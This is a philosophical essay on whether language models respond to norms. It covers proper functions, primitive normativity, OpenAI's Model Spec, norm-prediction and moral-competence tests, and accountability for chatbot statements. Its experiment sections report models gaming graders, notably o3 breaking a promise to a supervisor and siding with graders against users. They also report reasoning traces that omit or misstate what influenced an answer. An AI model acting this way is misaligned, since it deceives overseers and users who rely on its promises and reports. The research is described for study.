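Millikan, a student of Sellars, thinks he explained norms by people's dispositions to speak in certain ways and to correct each other. O'Shea suspects that she has misread him. Millikan agrees with Brandom that dispositions can't be enough, and her alternative starts from biology.

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Past hearts helped animals survive by pumping, not by thumping, so pumping is the heart's *proper function*. A heart that can no longer pump still has this function, which is why a doctor can say it is failing. A thing can have a function even if it usually fails to perform it. A deer may bolt at a hundred harmless rustles for every wolf, but the function of its alarm is still to help it escape wolves, because escaping wolves kept its ancestors alive.

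Learning can give something a function, as natural selection does, and Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this idea to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They argue that for the lists of numbers inside a network to be about something in the world, independently of how a reader interprets the output, they must carry information about that thing and have the function of carrying it.

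On this view, the information reaches models through people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still talk about it because the word came to us through a chain of other speakers. A model that learns from what those speakers wrote is another link in the chain.

The function is harder to establish, because pretraining measures success only by whether the network predicted the next token. In post-training, though, people often rank true answers above false ones, so the adjustments to the network depend partly on what is true. Training then preserves internal states because they helped the model get facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a false answer from such a model fails by a standard that the model's own learning established, whether or not a reader notices.

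More tentatively, they suggest that pretraining alone can produce such functions in narrow areas. Researchers trained a network only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board, which it used to predict legal moves. Putting a language model in charge of a robot doesn't give the model such functions if nobody adjusts it after the robot makes a mistake, such as dropping an apple.

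Coelho Mollo and Millière are careful not to claim that models understand anything, perform speech acts or have a concept of truth. They compare a model's states to cells in the visual cortex that represent the edges of objects, and can represent them incorrectly, without having any concept of an edge.

#### The function of a condolence

The account fits condolences less well than facts. A grader can look up whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. But when graders rank replies to "My father died this morning", the message is often invented, and they choose the reply they think a bereaved person would prefer. Pumping is the heart's function because it kept animals alive, whereas in these exercises "I'm so sorry" was not selected because it comforted anyone. The reply's function may therefore be only to satisfy graders. However, companies also collect ratings from real users, some of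 them bereaved, so real comfort may have played some part.

The two functions would be hard to separate. Suppose engineers have 1,000 comparisons between replies to bereaved people, and in 970 of them graders preferred the more comforting reply. Those 970 select equally for comforting people and for pleasing graders. Only the other 30 could distinguish the two, and all 30 select for pleasing graders, because a comparison records only which reply the graders preferred.

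Philosophers have a similar problem with the frog, whose response might be for flies or just for small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this worry misguided once we treat theories of representation as scientific explanations. That may be reasonable for frogs, since a biologist can explain the frog's behaviour equally well either way. It is less satisfying for a language model's reply, because much of what people want to know is whether the reply is for comforting someone or for pleasing graders.

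Millikan's account weakens Carchidi's claim that a model's outputs can go wrong only by the standards of the people using it. Engineers chose what to reward in training, as shepherds chose which dogs to breed. If a shepherd sells a sheepdog to a family in a city flat, its urge to circle the children is still for herding, because shepherds bred dogs for it, even though the family has no use for herding. Similarly, a model could fail by a standard that its training established, even if its present user doesn't share that standard.

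A heart that pumps properly doesn't have a reason for pumping, so behaviour can be right by its function without being right for a reason. Millikan argues that beliefs, desires and practical reasoning also have functions, because they help people survive when they work as they did in the past. By that standard, a language model's condolence could be right for a reason if the states that produced it had the function of responding to reasons. Post-training might have built such states, but we can't conclude that it has just because it involves selection.

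The account also depends heavily on history. Davidson imagined lightning striking a tree in a swamp and, by chance, rearranging its molecules into an exact copy of him. He thought the copy wouldn't mean anything by its words, and Millikan agrees. Similarly, a computer that filled in a network's weights at random could, though it is extremely unlikely, produce exactly those of a trained chatbot. This network would offer the same sympathy to the same people, but none of its states would have a proper function, so it couldn't even make a mistake. A copy that an engineer makes of the trained chatbot is different, because it inherits the chatbot's history. If this is right, no test of a finished model's behaviour could by itself establish whether the model has proper functions, and we would have to know where it came from.

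### Taking a response to be fitting

Hannah Ginsborg looks for the missing element in the learner's own attitude. In "Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules" (2011), she considers a child who has learned to count in twos and says "42" after "40". Asked why, the child may say only that it comes next. The child can't state a rule and has perhaps never thought about adding two, but she takes "42" to be the right thing to say after what she has said so far. Ginsborg calls this *primitive normativity*. The child's sense that the answer fits doesn't depend on recognising a rule, and it helps to explain how she could come to understand one.

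Ginsborg replies to Kripke's sceptic, who asked what makes it true that someone means addition by "+". On Ginsborg's account, Ines means addition if she is disposed to give sums and, when she does so, takes her answers to fit the way she used "+" before. Most of this account concerns dispositions, which can have any cause. Ines differs from a calculator because she has this attitude towards her answers.

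Ginsborg's account has difficulties even when applied to people. Tomas, who always forgets to carry, presumably feels that 115 fits 68 + 57 just as strongly as Ines feels that 125 does, so the attitude can't be what makes an answer correct. It is also unclear how a child could take something to fit without some idea of what not fitting would be, and that idea looks like the understanding Ginsborg wants to explain.

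The two-year-old who says "sorry" to her cousin may well have this attitude, since she might protest if her brother laughed instead. A model's probabilities don't show that it has this attitude too. In the earlier invented example, "sorry" had a probability of 0.90 and "glad" only 0.03, but a loaded die also lands on six more often than on other numbers without taking six to be right. A base model can likewise give a high probability to "and I still had to open the shop" without taking it to be a suitable reply. Post-training improves the replies by making suitable words more probable, but making a word more probable is not the same as taking it to be right.

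A model's assessments of its own replies are a better candidate. The model may write something clumsy, judge it to be clumsy and rewrite it, much as the two-year-old objects to her brother's laughter. For Ginsborg's child, however, taking an answer to fit is part of giving it, not a separate judgement made afterwards. If each response needed a further judgement to make it more than a reflex, that judgement would need another, and so on.

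Ginsborg also treats the attitude as a kind of awareness, and nothing about post-training shows that it produces awareness. Her account therefore gives less support than Sellars's or Millikan's to the claim that models' outputs are appropriate in the way human conduct is, though not because those outputs have causes. On her account, the origin of the chatbot with the randomly chosen weights also wouldn't matter if the chatbot did take its condolences to be fitting.

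### Teaching a model why a principle matters

A grader's mark shows a model which reply was better but not why. OpenAI has said it is trying to teach models more than which replies are better. On 29 October 2026 it published a new version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

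The new version removes most of the detailed advice on style and organises the rest around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people to make their own choices, and acting with care. Condolences come mainly under care, which includes attending to people's circumstances and following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the reorganisation is meant to explain why a model should act as it does, and that OpenAI is exploring ways to train models to understand the principles. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the company concedes its current models don't yet fully reflect the document.

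The rule "Offer sympathy when someone reports a death" could come with the explanation that the person may be in pain and shouldn't have to feel alone.

| Message | A model that learned only the rule | A model that responds to the reason |
|---|---|---|
| "My father died this morning." | It offers sympathy | It offers sympathy |
| "My father died this morning. He beat us for years, and I feel relieved." | It says how much he must miss his father | It says that relief is understandable and asks how he is |
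| "My father died this morning. Which office do I have to ring before noon?" | It offers a paragraph of sympathy before the answer | It offers a few kind words and the answer |
| "My wife left me this morning." | The rule doesn't apply | It offers sympathy |

Graders could teach a model to handle each of these messages separately, but they would have to think of them all beforehand. An explanation might also cover messages nobody had thought of.

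The explanation would still reach the model as text and change it by adjusting its weights, so it would be one more cause. That alone is no objection, since a father's explanations also affect a child through causes. But the explanation starts as OpenAI's reason for wanting the reply. On Davidson's view, it can be the model's reason only if it also helps to cause the reply in the right way. A model might recite the explanation perfectly and still produce condolences out of habit.

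The explanation would probably matter most to Sellars, because a learner who grasps the point of a rule is better placed to act on it and to use it to correct other people. It would matter least to Ginsborg, because the child in her example takes her own answers to be fitting before she could follow any explanation of them.

For Millikan, the answer would depend on which behaviour the training rewarded. If the exercises include messages for which the rule and the reason call for different replies, as in the second and third rows, training can select for responding to the reason. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. As training data, these examples would have the same weakness as the 970 comparisons, because rewarding a reply that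 every value supports can't teach the model which value to respond to.

It also matters which reason the model would learn. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, so a model might learn to console the bereaved man because OpenAI wants it to. We would think less of a friend who wrote to him only because her mother wanted her to. But OpenAI explains faithfulness as helping people pursue what matters to them, not as literal obedience. Infobae describes an example in which someone mentions that they like predictable hours and later asks a model to compare job offers. The model may take this preference into account, provided it says so and lets the person correct it.

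In that example, the model responds to something about the person, even though it learned to do so because OpenAI wanted it to. Similarly, the friend may have first learned to console people because her mother wanted her to, but she may now write to the man because his father has died.

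## What experiments show about how models respond to norms

A single condolence doesn't show whether a model is responding to the death, to the user's wording, or to what graders tend to like, but experimenters can find out by changing one of these and keeping the others the same. Suppose a model answers "My father died this morning" with "I'm so sorry". If it gives the same answer when the father has retired, the death made no difference. If it turns curt because the user misspelled "morning", it is responding to wording that shouldn't matter. If it drops the sympathy after learning that graders dislike it, it was responding at least partly to the graders' preferences.

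Experiments can show whether a model's behaviour depends on what a norm makes relevant, which is enough to rule out some explanations of that behaviour. They cannot show that the norm binds the model, for reasons that Kripke's sceptic and Brandom give and that also apply to people.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested whether models know the norms of everyday life. They combined 37 kinds of behaviour, such as laughing, crying and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church, to make 555 scenarios. A group of 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then had models estimate the average rating for every scenario.

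GPT-4.5 missed the average rating by 0.68 points on a typical scenario, which was closer than any of the 555 people came. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer than at least 98% of them. With estimates rounded to whole numbers, the only ratings people could give, all four models still came closer than at least 96% of the people.

The comparison favors the models because they estimated the average rating, while the people gave their own ratings. If half the raters give a scenario 3 and the other half give it 7, the average is 5 and every rater is off by two points. A model that answers 5 then beats them all, even though none of them has misunderstood anything. Strimling and colleagues reply that such a rating is less a personal preference than an estimate of what society accepts. They agree that future studies could give people and models the same task.

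People rated the appropriateness of reading in church at 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the model treated reading as a solitary activity that might disturb the service. People gave mumbling at the movies a 4, but all four models estimated below 2. Mumbling is usually bad manners, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. The models also tended to err in the same direction, perhaps because they learned from similar text. Some mistakes disappeared quickly, such as GPT-4.5's badly low estimate for waving to a friend in one's own room, which the later Claude Sonnet 4 got almost exactly right.

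The estimates depended on how the behaviour fitted the situation, as the norms do. Strimling and colleagues conclude that a system can learn such norms from language alone, without a body or a social life. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because people's ratings had also shaped these models in post-training. It also doesn't show what the models would do with the knowledge. Someone can know a norm well and use it to exploit people, as a con man who preys on widows does with the norms of condolence. Knowing familiar norms also differs from learning new ones, which the models in *Reading the Room* did badly.

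### Good answers and the grounds for them

In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a plan in *Nature* for testing whether models' moral answers rest on the right grounds. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of one co-author's university, the researchers distinguish *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. That co-author, the philosopher Joshua May, complains that people credit models with moral expertise although nobody has a test for it.

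*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes one obstacle, the "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Models' training data includes the standard test questions and experts' commentary on them, so the paper calls for questions that are not in that data. One of its examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

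A second obstacle is that moral judgements depend on many considerations at once. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and it is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. A good test would therefore vary the party and the weekday separately, and a competent model's verdict should change only with the party. If the test varied only the weekday, a model that condemned every lie would pass. Wording matters too, since researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

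The remaining obstacle is pluralism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a single stable one. The group behind the plan doesn't think a clever test can solve this, because morality varies across cultures. It suggests that countries may have to work together to develop their own tests.

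Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, object that existing tests mostly check whether models match human judgements. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, add that the usual scenarios come with their moral features already highlighted. They propose also testing whether a model can find those features for itself, weigh them, and recognise when it needs more information. For example, if someone asks whether to tell his mother how his father died, a sensible adviser would first ask about the many details he has left out.

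*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which eight models picked out the morally relevant features of a situation, with and without changes that had no moral importance. The changes affected how many features the models listed but had much less effect on the moral content of the lists. This is evidence against the idea that models respond only to wording. But the test didn't include changes that matter morally, so it doesn't show how models respond to those. It also doesn't show whether models act on the considerations they list.

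A model's justification doesn't show what the model acted on, either, even when it reads like a person's. In *A moral Turing test*, participants tried to tell whether a person or a model had written a justification. They did better than chance, but were right less than 75% of the time. They also agreed less with justifications they believed came from AI, whoever had written them.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

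Researchers usually test a model's stated reasons by planting a hint. For example, they ask a multiple-choice chemistry question and the model answers B. They ask again, adding that the user thinks the answer is C, and the model switches to C. Since nothing else has changed, the hint must have caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning trace mentions it. If the trace justifies C by chemistry alone, they call it *unfaithful*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer.

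There is a good deal of evidence that models' reasoning traces often leave out what influenced their answers. In an early experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models began choosing by position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, but their explanations never mentioned position. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time.

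Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the exercise with twelve models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and ran the models 41,832 times. Individual models acknowledged the hints that influenced their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. How developers had trained a model predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints about what the user believed 53.9% of the time, which was among the lowest rates for any kind of hint.

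These percentages are less precise than they look, because they depend on how one decides what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young applied three methods to the same cases and got overall rates as much as 12.9 points apart. He also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, and infers that models suppress what they have recognised. That inference may be too strong. A doctor who tells a patient the diagnosis may leave out that a colleague suggested it, simply because the patient asked only what was wrong.

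Young also reports that other researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles, and that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. Many students would similarly blame a textbook misprint for a wrong answer but not mention a friend who gave them a right one.

Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some of its internal features behaved like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and others calculated the sum. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it said it had added the digits and carried the one. Unlike Tomas, who forgets to carry, Haiku described a carry it hadn't performed. The method it described does give 95, so its explanation would justify the answer. But the explanation was wrong about how Haiku had reached it, presumably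 because the model had learned how people explain sums and not how it does them itself.

Traces are sometimes more reliable than this. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. On easier tasks it can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing out reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason are more faithful than others but far from perfect. A short condolence requires little reasoning, so a trace about the norms of condolence is probably one of the less trustworthy ones.

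Researchers can check more directly whether the trace affects the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) alters the trace and tests whether the answer changes. For example, researchers could replace "The user is bereaved, so the reply should be short and warm" with "The user wants a detailed list" and let the model continue. If it still wrote two kind sentences, the original line probably had little effect on the reply. *Position* (2026) describes another test, which changes whatever fact the model cited as decisive. If bereavement was the reason for a short reply, the model should write more freely to someone whose father has moved house rather than died.

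A trace can also leave out a norm that did guide the reply. Leibo and colleagues discuss two people who behave appropriately towards each other while thinking only about the subject of their conversation. We would not expect either of them to think "I should not interrupt". So a trace that never mentions condolence is weak evidence that the norm of offering condolences played no part.

#### People who explain themselves after the fact

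People do badly on similar tests. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 behaved in a very similar way.

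In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give participants the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often explained a choice they hadn't made, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

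These experiments can't be used to judge whether people or models explain themselves less accurately, because in both cases the researchers chose conditions likely to produce false explanations. But if a false explanation showed that a speaker never responds to reasons, we would have to say the same of the shoppers and the patients with disconnected hemispheres. A fairer conclusion is that neither people's accounts of themselves nor models' traces are good evidence about their reasons without an independent check.

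### Pleasing the grader

The hardest explanation to rule out is that a model does whatever it expects graders to reward, since comforting people and pleasing graders usually call for the same reply. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two. The paper comes from researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems.

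One way to test for reward-seeking is to write in the prompt what the grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work by Højmark and colleagues, gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 answered 4. But models often recognise such a set-up as a test, and may then side with the user because they expect the real graders to reward that.

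So the researchers trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbook passages. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The documents never show a model acting on either preference, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both then took a test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they couldn't complete their programming task without it.

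| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise after reading the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high in the first condition as in the second for the early version, and nearly seventy times as high for the late version. Before reading any of the documents, the late version had broken its promise about as often as it did in the first condition, so the main change was the fall to 9% in the second. It could keep a promise, and mostly did after reading documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty, even though they also described leadership as wanting the task finished.

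A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, with four versions of o3 and fourteen sets of tasks. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users, against leadership and against an invented European law. Its behaviour changed much less over training when the documents set any two of those other parties against each other, so a better ability to absorb documents alone doesn't explain the shift toward the grader.

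To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, one to please the grader, one the user and one leadership, and tested whether they could tell the copies apart. They mostly could, though the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on programming tests. On one matter of style, this model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

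The o3 results come from a single training run that included no safety training, so they don't describe the model the public used. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and a model that responds to graders in those exercises could respond to something else in conversation. However, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports of related signs in newer models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, an internal monitor found traces of awareness of a grader in Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its scores.

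Under the norm of keeping promises, it matters whether one has promised, not who is marking. The late version of o3 did poorly by that standard. But people also care who is marking. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. They agreed with the wrong answer about a third of the time, and much less often when they could write their answers in private. In 1997 Daniel Batson and colleagues let people decide whether they or a stranger would get the better of two tasks, and offered them a coin to toss. A fair toss would have given the better task to about half of those who tossed the coin, but far more than half took it, so they seem to have cared more about looking fair than being fair.

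We conclude from this that approval is often part of the reason people are fair, not that nobody is ever fair for fairness's sake. We trust people more after seeing how they act when they have nothing to gain from being fair. Højmark and colleagues worry that a model that seeks approval will become unpredictable when it has nothing to gain from behaving well. Their results justify the worry for one version of one model, which isn't enough to say that every model's good conduct depends on a grader.

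### Withdrawing a claim

These experiments measure what a model does, but followers of Brandom care more about how it handles what it has already said. Muhammad tried to test this in November 2025 with a single conversation, which illustrates how such a test could work. He asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It answered that adults should be free to choose, that AI companions can provide "genuine comfort" but also carry risks such as dependency, and that regulation would therefore be better than a ban.

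Muhammad then asked the model to reconsider in terms of "manipulative targeting" and the "commodification of intimacy". It accepted these as serious concerns, pointed out that we regulate social media and dating apps instead of banning them, and kept its conclusion. He objects that the appeal to free choice is much weaker if companies exploit lonely people, and that the model never explained why regulation would still be enough.

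Finally, he told it to assume that long-term studies had found that AI companions make people more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. The model wrote that this would contradict the benefits it had claimed, and that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm was severe and widespread. But it kept to conditional phrases such as "if the data showed" and never wrote that its claim about comfort had been false, so Muhammad doesn't count this as a real withdrawal.

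This is a harsh reading. The studies were imaginary, and someone who is asked to suppose something can reasonably answer with "if". It also isn't clear that the model had anything to withdraw. Whisky can give a lonely man genuine comfort every evening while it ruins his health, so a finding about long-term harm doesn't show that the comfort wasn't genuine. The model needed to give up only the broader claim that the benefits outweigh the harm, and it did weaken that claim.

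A stronger version of the test would use a plain contradiction and a real source. For example, after a model says that a ferry runs on Thursdays, the user could upload the company's notice of a strike. Twenty messages later, the user could ask for a travel plan without mentioning the ferry. A model that had really withdrawn its claim would leave the Thursday ferry out of the plan, whatever it had said earlier about being wrong. Repeating the test with many claims and several models would show whether the result was typical.

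Muhammad concedes that many people would hedge in the same way, but argues that others can hold them to what they said, now or next month, and that the revision then binds them. This may be the right account of commitment, but it means the difference lies in how people treat the speaker afterwards, which his three questions to the model couldn't have detected.

### What the positions predicted

Carchidi expects models to match human standards more and more closely because engineers keep adjusting them until they do. The results on everyday norms fit that expectation, but the results on broken promises fit it less well. Two copies of a model faced the same task, and one broke its promise nearly ten times as often as the other because of what it had learned beforehand, so the prompt alone didn't determine their behavior. Carchidi could answer by broadening "input", as he does for agents, to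 include what a model was trained on.

The same result is a bigger problem for Gubelmann, who thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a model has malfunctioned or done wrong on purpose. The late version of o3 could keep its promise, and whether it did depended on what it would gain. Similarly, a model that scores badly on purpose could have scored well. Gubelmann can still say that training gave o3 the goal of pleasing the grader at the expense of users and developers, but nobody meant to give it that goal, so it doesn't look much like a rule that engineers imposed. Models also estimate everyday norms well, which is awkward for those who think that social understanding requires a living body, although they would expect the kind of mistakes that models make about churches and cinemas.

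Sambrotta holds that models learn which words go together but not what follows from what. If so, morally irrelevant changes should often disrupt their judgement. The opposite answers to identical questions support him, while the test of eight models counts against him. The studies of unfaithful traces support him less than they seem to, because for Brandom, giving a reason means committing yourself to a claim that supports another, rather than reporting what caused you to make it. A shopper who defends her choice of stockings by their quality has given a reason in this sense, even though their position made her choose them. The relevant evidence is how models behave when someone challenges them, and one conversation about AI companions provides very little of it.

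Leighton's view that models respond to norms without owning what they say fits that conversation quite well. But Højmark and colleagues found that on programming tasks a model responded to the grader instead of to the norms, and nobody knows how far this extends to apologies and corrections in ordinary conversation.

Leibo and colleagues can explain more of the results than the others. They expect a system that completes patterns to pick up norms from text, and they expect both people and models to invent reasons. They also hold that disapproval can influence someone who only hears about it. This fits the finding that the copies of o3 changed their behaviour after only reading about what the grader rewarded. But in their theory, approval makes something normative only when it is widespread in a community, and the late version of o3 still tended to side with an automatic grader's preferred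 programming style after reading that developers around the world preferred a different one.

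## Who answers for what a model says

When someone says something false, others can ask them to justify it, take it back or make up for the harm it did. A chatbot can produce text that looks like any of these responses, but it is hard to say whether anyone has then justified the claim, taken it back or made up for the harm.

Suppose the cousin buys a £200 suit for the funeral and it doesn't fit. He asks the shop's chatbot how long he has to return it, and it answers "60 days", although the shop's policy allows only 30. He sends the suit back on day 45, and the shop refuses to refund him. He will probably complain that the shop told him 60 days, or that the chatbot did. Philosophers disagree about whether either complaint is literally true.

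### Speaking for the company

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, separates the content of a message from its force, which is what someone does by uttering it, such as warning or promising. He thinks a machine can be the source of the content. For example, Google Maps may give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that no one has ever thought of. A thermometer can't be the source of its readings, because its designer knows in advance what it will show at any temperature.

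Nickel calls a system of this kind a *speech actant*. It composes and delivers its own messages, usually responds to evidence and to what is relevant, and could in principle be insincere. His example of insincerity is a navigation system that sends drivers past a coffee retailer's stores because the retailer paid the system's engineers.

A message has force only if someone can take responsibility for it, and Nickel considers it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise. He compares the computer to an eight-year-old, Lisa, whose father Bart sends her to buy flour. She picks the brand, but anyone who wonders why the family bought wholewheat should ask Bart. Similarly, the chatbot composes the words "60 days", but the shop makes the statement. Nickel calls this *proxy speech*.

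However, a company may deny that the machine was speaking for it. Nickel imagines an airline whose automated system sells tickets without accounting for a recent price rise. The airline claims that the sales don't bind it because they didn't reflect its intentions. Nickel expects laws and institutions to settle such disputes. His account shows who could be held responsible, but not why a company has to accept that responsibility.

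Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, say that a proxy succeeds in speaking for a person or body by acting within the commitments they already have. A state that taxes income at 6% is committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, so an official who writes to that person for the money makes the demand on the state's behalf. They argue that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could do the official's job. It would need objectives, but not consciousness or the complicated intentions about its audience that many theories of speech require.

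If the chatbot had said "30 days", it would have expressed a commitment the shop already had. The shop had no commitment to "60 days", so the account covers only the correct answer, and the cousin wants somebody to answer for the mistaken one. Green and Michel offer only sufficient conditions, so they can accept that something else makes "60 days" the shop's statement. Perhaps it is that the shop invited customers to rely on the chatbot, as it would with a human clerk. That seems right, but then the chatbot's answer would create the shop's commitment rather than express an existing one.

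Calling the chatbot a proxy may also leave open whether it can speak for itself. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, report a dilemma from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn. Someone who reads out a script only passes on another person's assertion, but someone with more freedom, such as a spokeswoman answering questions, makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks. She therefore needs whatever abilities assertion requires. The shop's chatbot composes its answers, so it seems more like the spokeswoman. If the cousin had asked a general-purpose chatbot about the shop's policy, it would be hard to identify anyone it was speaking for.

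### An early form of assertion

Williams and Bayne themselves think chatbots make *proto-assertions*, as toddlers do. Their example is a toddler who says "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She may only partly understand the word, and she doesn't worry about her reputation for accuracy, but her answer has a good deal in common with her older brother's claim that he went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne compare her to a child who can take a few hesitant steps and is on the way to walking.

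On this view, understanding, beliefs, intentions, awareness of what an audience knows and responsiveness to norms can all be partly present. Williams and Bayne cite an experiment on two models from Meta's LLaMA family that found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting this activity one way made the models treat false statements as true, and shifting it the other way made them treat true statements as false. Williams and Bayne conclude that models probably have states that are at least somewhat like beliefs and affect their output.

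The chatbot's "60 days" would then be a proto-assertion. The chatbot presented it as a fact, and could have tried to defend it or taken it back. This would explain why its answer seems more like a clerk's answer than a thermometer reading.

*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) rejects this kind of view, arguing that models can't learn or understand causal relations and that understanding other minds depends on understanding causes. But even if models can't understand other minds, Williams and Bayne can point out that children under three arguably can't either, and we still treat what those children say as at least something like assertion.

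A more practical difficulty is that the shop either owes the cousin £200 or doesn't. Green and Michel deny that anyone can promise or assert something to a degree. Williams and Bayne could reply that sharp rules can apply to abilities that develop gradually, as when the law sets a minimum age for signing contracts. But somebody would have to choose the threshold, and the theory leaves open who answers for a speaker below it. If a toddler tells a visitor that Mummy will pay for the visitor's taxi, the visitor can't hold the toddler or the mother to it.

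### A game of make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts the common view that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, since the chatbot has no intention to communicate and follows no conventions. He thinks users supply the meaning through make-believe. In the same way, an actor can stab Caesar with a banana if the audience is supposed to imagine a dagger, whatever the farmer who grew the banana intended.

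Mallory applies this to a story about ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. She had watched him write the program. Weizenbaum concluded that it could produce delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than someone who cries when a character dies in a play, and that she may simply not have wanted a colleague to watch.

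People can also learn facts through make-believe. Someone who says the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites listeners to imagine Italy as a boot, but also tells them where Crotone is. The cousin could likewise pretend that a clerk is answering him and learn the shop's real policy, as long as the system is reliable.

This explains what Mallory could gain from a correct answer better than what anyone owes him for a wrong one. If children playing shop promised him a refund, he wouldn't be entitled to it. He could say the shop gave him a faulty instrument, like a map with a street in the wrong place. That may be a good reason for the shop to pay, but it would mean the shop supplied a bad product, not that it broke a promise.

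Another customer might receive the same answer and believe that a human clerk typed it. Mallory accepts that such people are mistaken, not pretending. But it would be strange if the shop owed only one of the two customers a refund, and a theory about what users imagine doesn't explain why their claims are equally good.

Mallory also says that advanced chatbots produce characters that are more convincing than those of older programs, but no more real. He treats using a pocket calculator as make-believe too. Williams and Bayne object that chatbots are closer to human speakers in substance, not only in appearance. A chatbot can give reasons for its answer and retract it, whereas a calculator can only display another number. Mallory limits his theory to the systems that existed when he wrote, and allows that later ones might be able to speak.

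### Having something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs that function, but they argue that nobody can yet sanction the system for what it says.

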